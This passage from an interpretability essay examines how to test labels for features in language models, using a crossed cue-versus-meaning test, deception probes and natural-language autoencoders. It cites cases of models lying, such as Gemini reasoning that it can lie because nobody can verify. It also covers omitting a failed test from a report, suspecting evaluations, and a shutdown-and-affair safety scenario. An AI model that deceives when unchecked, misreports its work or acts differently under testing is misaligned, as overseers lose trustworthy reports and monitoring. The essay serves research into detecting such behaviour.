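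Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes, which is the kind of deception that safety researchers worry about most. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the opossum.

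One kind of evidence is what the model represents as true. *Telling FIBS* (2026) establishes a model's belief separately, then tests whether a probe can detect if the model's answer under pressure still matches it. The paper also studies models from China that repeat the government's position on sensitive questions. Such a model may represent the position as false and still recite it out of habit. Smith and colleagues add that a prompt can change what a model represents as true. If it does, an answer that contradicts the model's earlier ones may be honest.

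The other kind of evidence is whether the statement depends on the listener. Smith and colleagues suggest testing whether a dog that whines to go out, as if it needed the toilet, gives up when its owner is plainly sceptical. In Secret Agenda, researchers could tell the model that the other players have already seen its card, or that they would happily elect a Fascist Leader. A model that lies to mislead should then have no reason to call itself a Liberal, whereas one that denies the accusation out of habit would carry on. A feature for deception should be active when the model says "I am a Liberal" to players who might believe it, and much less active when it says the same words to players who all know they are false.

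Some models also write out their reasoning, which is the closest thing we have to the evidence of intention that Gombrich wanted from artists. Before its speech, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that "since the system can't verify, you can lie". Smith and colleagues think such reasoning is a sound basis for labels in current models, though it may not remain so. But the prompt had already stated that nobody could check.

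Passing these tests would not rule out role-play, since an actor playing Iago also fits his lies to what Othello believes. The distinction matters less for monitoring when a real user is relying on the answer. The label "contradicts what the model represents as true" is then easier to establish than "deception", but it would not cover a model that reports nine successful tests and leaves out the tenth. Probes can also miss omissions. Luikham trained a probe on instructed deception to distinguish omissions, fabrications and honest replies, and it recognised only 39 per cent of the spontaneous omissions.

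## What each kind of label requires

For the lie detectors, the label "contradicts what the assistant normally says" was closer to being justified than "deception", because it claims less about meaning and leaves less to test. Philosophers and interpretability researchers have proposed general conditions for saying that part of a network represents something. These conditions are a good start, but they don't specify whether a label refers to a form, a convention or what somebody is conveying.

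### When a network represents a concept

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept: it activates when the network receives instances of the concept, and removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. A part that represents addition, for example, would be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network would fail at sums it could do before. Freiesleben allows representation to be partial, as when a child can add positive numbers but not negative ones. He applies the conditions to single neurons and finds that many activate only weakly with the concept they supposedly represent and do not play its role in the network's predictions.

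He counts something as a human concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. The letters "coff", the drink and a polite offer of coffee would all qualify. The "coff" feature in Llama meets both conditions for the spelling, since it was active on "coffin" and suppressing it made the model write "casket". Researchers can therefore use the conditions to confirm a label that is already precise, but not to decide whether "references to coffee" means the letters or the drink.

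Freiesleben also describes Boge's view that networks develop "functional concept proxies" instead of concepts. A proxy serves the same function as a concept in certain contexts without capturing the concept's meaning or its relations to other concepts. CLIP's happiness neuron fits this description well, because a smile can stand in for happiness in some contexts, but not when someone is smiling only for a photographer.

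Part of the confusion comes from the word "feature", which researchers use both for something inside a network and for the thing it responds to. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend separating the vehicle, the internal part that carries information, from the content, what that part represents. Feature number 20,417 is a vehicle, and its label is a claim about its content. Philosophers still disagree about what makes a vehicle represent cats rather than dogs or "cat-shaped things". Choosing between "cats" and "cat-shaped things" means choosing between a conventional label and a surface one.

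Williams and colleagues list several things that might determine what a vehicle represents, including its relation to inputs, to outputs, to training examples or to other vehicles. The choice among these can change the label. The "coff" feature represents a few letters if we go by everything that activates it, but it might count as representing coffee if we go by its training examples, in which coffee is presumably much more common than coffins.

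Räz (2023) explains in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* that more examples may not help, because even a correct list of the things that activate a neuron is compatible with several meanings. A network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see an aeroplane, and any set of ordinary aeroplane photographs will fit both descriptions.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use three tests for a feature's label. A Golden Gate Bridge feature should be sensitive (active when the bridge comes up) and specific (most strongly active only for the bridge), and it should affect what the model writes. The specificity test is meant to exclude features that respond more broadly, to bridges or famous landmarks in general. But on English text, a feature for the bridge's name could pass all three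 tests just as well as a feature for the bridge itself.

The most detailed account of evidence is by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*. They sort claims by a three-step ladder that Judea Pearl devised for causal questions, and illustrate it with a model's refusal to answer:

| Step | Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | activity at some layer predicts whether the model refuses | one can read off refusal there | the model computes refusal there |
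| Intervention | changing the activity changes how often the model refuses | the change has this effect under the conditions tested | this is *the* refusal mechanism |
| Counterfactual | a different activity would have produced a refusal on this particular prompt | the claim about this prompt | the same for other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues place automatic labels on the lowest step because a high score shows only that the label predicts activations. Readers often take the same label as a top-step claim about what the feature stands for.

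This correction is useful, but moving up the ladder doesn't establish which kind of meaning a label should name. The "casket" result comes from an intervention, so it is on the second step, yet it supports a label about spelling. Joshi and colleagues get closer to the problem when they discuss which explanations a given set of observations can distinguish. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can recover them separately. They compare this with two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Similarly, telling whether a feature responds to a cue or to the meaning that usually accompanies it requires a passage that contains only one of them.

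*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common framework with five dimensions for evaluating claims about a network's internals, and cites recent calls for such claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. A label cannot be falsifiable until it specifies which kind of meaning it refers to, because a passage that refutes the label under one kind of meaning may confirm it under another.

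### Standards in rising order

No research group has adopted the standards in this table. They are a proposal, though individual researchers have already run most of the tests.

| Kind of label | What should activate the feature | What should not |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | the cue, in any surroundings | similar forms that the label excludes |
| Conventional | different signs with the same accepted meaning | look-alikes with another meaning, and things merely associated with it |
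| Contextual | the same words in a situation that gives them the meaning, and other words that convey it | the same words in a situation that gives them a different meaning |

A surface label requires the cue to be sufficient to activate the feature. A good test is to insert a few words into unrelated web text, as Ma and colleagues did with supposed reasoning features. Failing a harder test does not by itself justify giving a feature a surface label. For example, a feature that is inactive on "He kicked the bucket" may respond to the word "die", but it may also respond to short sentences in the past tense.

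Testing a conventional label requires signs that share as little as possible apart from their accepted meaning. Greek text about the Golden Gate Bridge and a photograph of it are strong evidence, but a synonym with the same root is weak evidence. The test also needs look-alikes, including one for each way the label might be wrong. For a coffee feature, these would include passages about coffins and tea. The test should include associated things too, because some neurons respond to them, as CLIP's Spider-Man neuron does to ordinary spiders. If associated things activate the feature, it may be a topic feature, and "topic" should be part of the label.

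A contextual label requires evidence that the feature's response changes when only the situation changes. One test is to compare its response to "I'm dying here" when the speaker is an injured climber and when he is a man in a hammock. Another is the message about Tylenol, where the "afraid" vector in Claude became more active as the dose increased. Researchers should also swap the details of the situations, because the feature may be responding to a detail such as the hammock. They also need at least one passage that conveys the meaning without any of the usual words for it, like the surgeon's "I'm so sorry".

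None of these results shows that the model uses the meaning. Testing that requires an intervention, for any kind of label, and a comparison with random changes of the same size. In one of the deception experiments, random directions alone made about a third of the replies honest. The rival labels should also predict different outcomes for the intervention. When researchers suppressed the "coff" feature, a label about death predicted a change of subject and a label about spelling predicted a synonym, so "casket" helped decide between them. The invented story of gentlemen lifting their hats on a railway platform would not help, because the rival labels don't predict different outcomes there.

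### The crossed test

A crossed test puts these comparisons into numbers. Researchers sort passages into four groups by whether they contain the cue and whether they have the meaning. In each group they record the activation rate, *r*, which is the share of passages on which the feature exceeds a threshold fixed in advance. The first small digit is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent, and the second does the same for the meaning. For a feature with the label "death", the groups might look like this:

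| | Someone has died | Nobody has died |
|---|---|---|
| With "die" or one of its forms | r₁₁: "He died on Tuesday." | r₁₀: "I'm dying for a coffee." |
| Without it | r₀₁: "He kicked the bucket." | r₀₀: "He bought a bucket." |

The effect of the cue is the average difference it makes with the meaning held constant, and the effect of the meaning is the average difference it makes with the cue held constant:

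effect of cue = ½[(r₁₁ − r₀₁) + (r₁₀ − r₀₀)]

effect of meaning = ½[(r₁₁ − r₁₀) + (r₀₁ − r₀₀)]

Suppose that out of 10,000 ordinary passages, 450 report a death using the word, 50 report one without it, 50 use the word for something else, and the remaining 9,450 neither report a death nor use the word. The table compares three invented features. Its last column gives the percentage of passages for which the label "death" correctly predicts whether the feature is active.

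| Feature | r₁₁ | r₁₀ | r₀₁ | r₀₀ | Effect of cue | Effect of meaning | Label correct on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the word | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 98.9 |
| Mostly follows the meaning | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 99.6 |
| Needs both | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 99.1 |

On ordinary text, the word detector appears to match its label very well. The label is right for almost 99 per cent of passages, and 90 per cent of those that activate the feature report a death. These scores are high because the word and the meaning nearly always occur together, and because most passages contain neither. Even a feature that was never active would agree with the label 95 per cent of the time. In the crossed test, all four groups have the same number of passages, and the meaning makes almost no difference to the feature's activation.

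The third feature shows why researchers should publish the four rates and not just the two effects. It is rarely active unless both the word and the meaning are present, so it would miss most reports of a death that use other words. An accurate but awkward label would be "reports of a death that use the word". The two effects alone, both 0.45, could suggest a feature that responds half to the word and half to the meaning.

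Testing a contextual label requires a second round with different groups. The cue is now any word or phrase that conventionally stands for death, including idioms, and the meaning is that someone is conveying a death. "He kicked the bucket" therefore moves to the group with both the cue and the meaning, and the surgeon's apology replaces it in the group with only the meaning. A feature can do very well in the first round but badly in the second, which would support a conventional label.

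### What the disputes about pictures add

Researchers can't work out from the formulas which cue to vary. Panofsky's argument about Maffei's picture was testable because he compared two named women and said what would count against his choice. His account of the Arnolfini portrait was much harder to refute, since an ordinary-looking object could count as a disguised symbol. Researchers should therefore write down the rival labels, and what each predicts, before they look at the activations. They should also decide in advance how long to search for counterexamples, because a search as persistent as the one for the reasoning features would turn up counterexamples to most labels.

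A list of rival labels can still leave out the right one. Räz applies the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's argument that the best explanation on a list may be the best of a bad lot. The code-error feature in Claude went through three wrong labels before a better one was found. Someone should therefore read the passages where the winning label fails, because a better label is likely to come from them.

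Frequencies matter here as much as they did for the sword and the dish. An active feature is poor evidence of a meaning if the cue alone activates it nearly as often, just as a dog was poor evidence of marital faith. Among passages that contain the word "die", the relevant ratio is r₁₁/r₁₀, which is about 1.02 for the word detector and 6.7 for the feature that mostly follows the meaning. If one in ten of these passages reports a death, activity in the word detector leaves the probability of a death report at about 10 per cent, while activity in the other feature raises it to 43 per cent. Someone using that second feature as an alarm would still get more false alarms than correct ones.

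These rates can change completely with the kind of text. Empty space under a figure meant an apparition to Rogier van der Weyden and almost nothing to the painter of the city of Nain. "He has left us" usually reports a death in an obituary and a new job in an office email. A feature's rates on one kind of text may therefore be useless for another. Sarcasm detectors that worked on synthetic text, for example, failed on human speech. Researchers should repeat the crossed test for every kind of text on which people will rely on the label. For the same reason, they should include in the label the layer and token at which they measured the feature.

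Finally, a conventional label has to specify whose convention it describes. Freiesleben requires only a single human user, which is too weak because a convention needs a community. The circle of thumb and forefinger means approval in one country and an insult in another, and CLIP's association of Pepe the Frog with Russia is an American one. Even within a conversation, speaker and listeners can disagree about whether a remark was sarcastic. If a feature reflects an association that nobody intended, as CLIP's terrorism/Islam neuron does, the label is symptomatic, and the evidence has to include the texts or captions the network learned from.

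### Do people do any better?

A network can rely on cues and still merit a conventional label, since people rely on cues too. Museum visitors recognise Saint Peter by his keys, and a curator in Berlin took Judith for Salome because of a dish. The standards require that other evidence be able to override a cue when it misleads, as the maid, the soldier and the city should have overridden the dish.

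A version of this objection that is harder to answer is that a language model receives only text, so a change of meaning can reach it only through a change of wording. If a test removes the word "die", the feature may be responding to the ambulance, and if the ambulance is removed too, it may be responding to the grieving family. There is always another cue that could explain the feature's activity, so a contextual label is never final. But each new test the feature passes makes the alternative explanation longer. If a feature follows the meaning through idioms, apologies, swapped settings and several languages, the contextual label becomes the simpler hypothesis, because the list of cues needed to explain the feature's activity eventually amounts to a description of how people convey a death.

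### Meaning spread over many features

The tests examine one feature at a time, but a model may represent a meaning with hundreds of features together. Each of those features can fail a crossed test even if the model represents the meaning well. CLIP, for instance, could recognise San Francisco although nobody had found a neuron for it. A failed test is therefore evidence against a feature's label, but not evidence that the model fails to represent the meaning. Researchers can run the same test on a combination of features or on a probe. They should then use new kinds of passages, because a probe can more easily learn the quirks of its training examples, as the probe for hidden emotions in Claude apparently did.

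Grindrod argues that language models embody a form of holism, the view that words get their meaning from their relations to other words. A model represents words as positions in a space, with similar words close together. Two models can place "king" at different positions and still capture the same meaning, provided its nearest neighbours are the same in both. SAE features seem to conflict with this view, because they suggest that the meaning of "king" might be a combination of parts such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". Grindrod concludes that holism is still tenable as long as the features are countable.

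A label describes when a feature is active, and researchers can measure this whichever theory of meaning is correct. They can therefore label a single feature even if holism is true and a word has meaning only through its relations to other words. Holism does give them a good reason to test a conventional label against many neighbouring words. If they have shown only that a feature is active for coffee and inactive for tax law, they know very little about how it responds to tea, espresso and breakfast.

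### Blurred levels and the cost of testing

Conventions often begin as someone's new use of a word. An ironic phrase that enough people repeat becomes a stock phrase, and for a while it is unclear whether a listener is applying a convention or working out what the speaker wants to convey. Such cases are a serious problem for sorting features into three categories, but the crossed test gives two numbers that can take any value between −1 and 1, so borderline cases should produce borderline results. The label must still make a definite claim. "Phrases that stand for death, with a weaker response when the speaker is joking" is a better label than "death" with an unstated meaning, even though it fits none of the three categories.

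A more practical objection is the amount of work the test requires. One round takes 200 passages per feature, with 50 in each of the four groups, which gives a margin of error of at most about 0.14 in each direction for either effect. Roughly 12 million features of the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet were active in a large sample, so testing them all would take about 2.4 billion passages. A language model can write 200 passages quickly, but it tends to repeat itself, and a person has to check that each passage belongs in its group.

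Only the few labels that someone wants to cite as evidence or build into a safety system need the full tests. A researcher browsing for ideas can use an untested label if it is marked as untested, and "topic" is a sensible default.

Some researchers would go further and skip the question of meaning. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress empirically. If a feature reliably detects one type of fraudulent email, its label may not matter. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task doesn't show where else a method will work. A bank that moves the fraud detector from English emails to Spanish phone calls will want to know whether the feature detects fraud or the phrase "urgent transfer".

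### Tools that translate activity into sentences

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change over the past year. In the 3 December *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team once aimed mainly to break models down into interpretable components and now gives priority to research that can help safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way. The team already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but it does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

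Some of these tools return single words. The Jacobian lens reads out concepts from a model's middle layers as tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards some spurious tokens. A token such as "fear" has the same ambiguity as a one-word label. It could indicate that the word is about to appear, that the text is about fear, or that someone in the text is afraid.

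Other tools write whole sentences, which can be more exact. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One copy receives the list of numbers that the original model holds at some token and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The other receives only those paragraphs and has to reconstruct the numbers. As in an SAE, training rewards a close reconstruction, but here the information has to pass through text instead of a few active features. The researchers measure success by the fraction of the variation in activity that the reconstruction captures:

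FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activity)

Both copies were first trained on summaries of the text up to the token in question, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Full training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. But the two copies probably did not develop a private code, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly.

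One of the team's investigations shows the advantage over ordinary labels. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. A feature label might have been "Russian", whereas the descriptions included a claim about the situation, that the user's first language was really Russian. The word "vodka" in the message was a possible cue, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". They later found the likely cause in the training data, where someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English and left the answers untranslated.

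The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a source that doesn't appear in the text. Statements about the general theme were true more often than specific ones, and statements that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Similarly, feature labels usually get the topic right, and anything more specific needs a test. But safety monitoring depends on specific statements, such as "the model suspects that this is a test", which nobody can check by rereading the text.

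Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore varied how likely the model was to suspect a test. They compared test scenarios with real use, rewrote scenarios to make them more realistic, and steered the model's awareness of being tested. Each change moved the tool's results in the expected direction, even where the model wrote almost nothing about being tested. Rewriting the scenarios comes closest to meeting the standard for a contextual label, because the task can stay much the same while the situation becomes more believable.

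A conversation counted as showing awareness if a description at any of 50 random tokens mentioned an evaluation. In a control group of 50 real coding conversations, the tool flagged only 2. If each token had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the tool would flag 39 per cent of conversations.

But both of those conversations were about designing evaluations, so the tool had detected the topic without any sign that the model suspected a test. Some of the descriptions that counted as awareness merely recognised the format of a well-known programming benchmark. "Evaluation awareness" therefore covers both recognising a benchmark's format and suspecting that a realistic situation has been staged. A crossed test would have to separate the two, for example by including a realistic test scenario that looks nothing like a benchmark and a message from a real customer that contains a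 benchmark question.

The tool that writes the descriptions is also a language model. If the activity reveals that the text is about an engineer's affair and a plan to shut down an AI system, the tool could guess that this is a safety test, whether or not the original model represented any suspicion. The descriptions may therefore include the tool's own guesses, although Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method to the public, is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Training discourages such guesses only if they make the reconstruction worse. When the researchers deleted statements one at a time, removing true ones worsened the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular statement was false.

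Interventions are the best check available. In one experiment, a user asked Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt said even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the tool's description of Claude's activity, converted both versions back into activity and steered the model with the difference. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random change of the same kind. The edit mentioned no particular answer, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word. In another experiment, they changed a planned rhyme in the description from "rabbit" to "mouse", and the steering succeeded only about half the time. The edited description contained the new word, so this result is weaker evidence that the tool had found a plan rather than a word the model was about to write.
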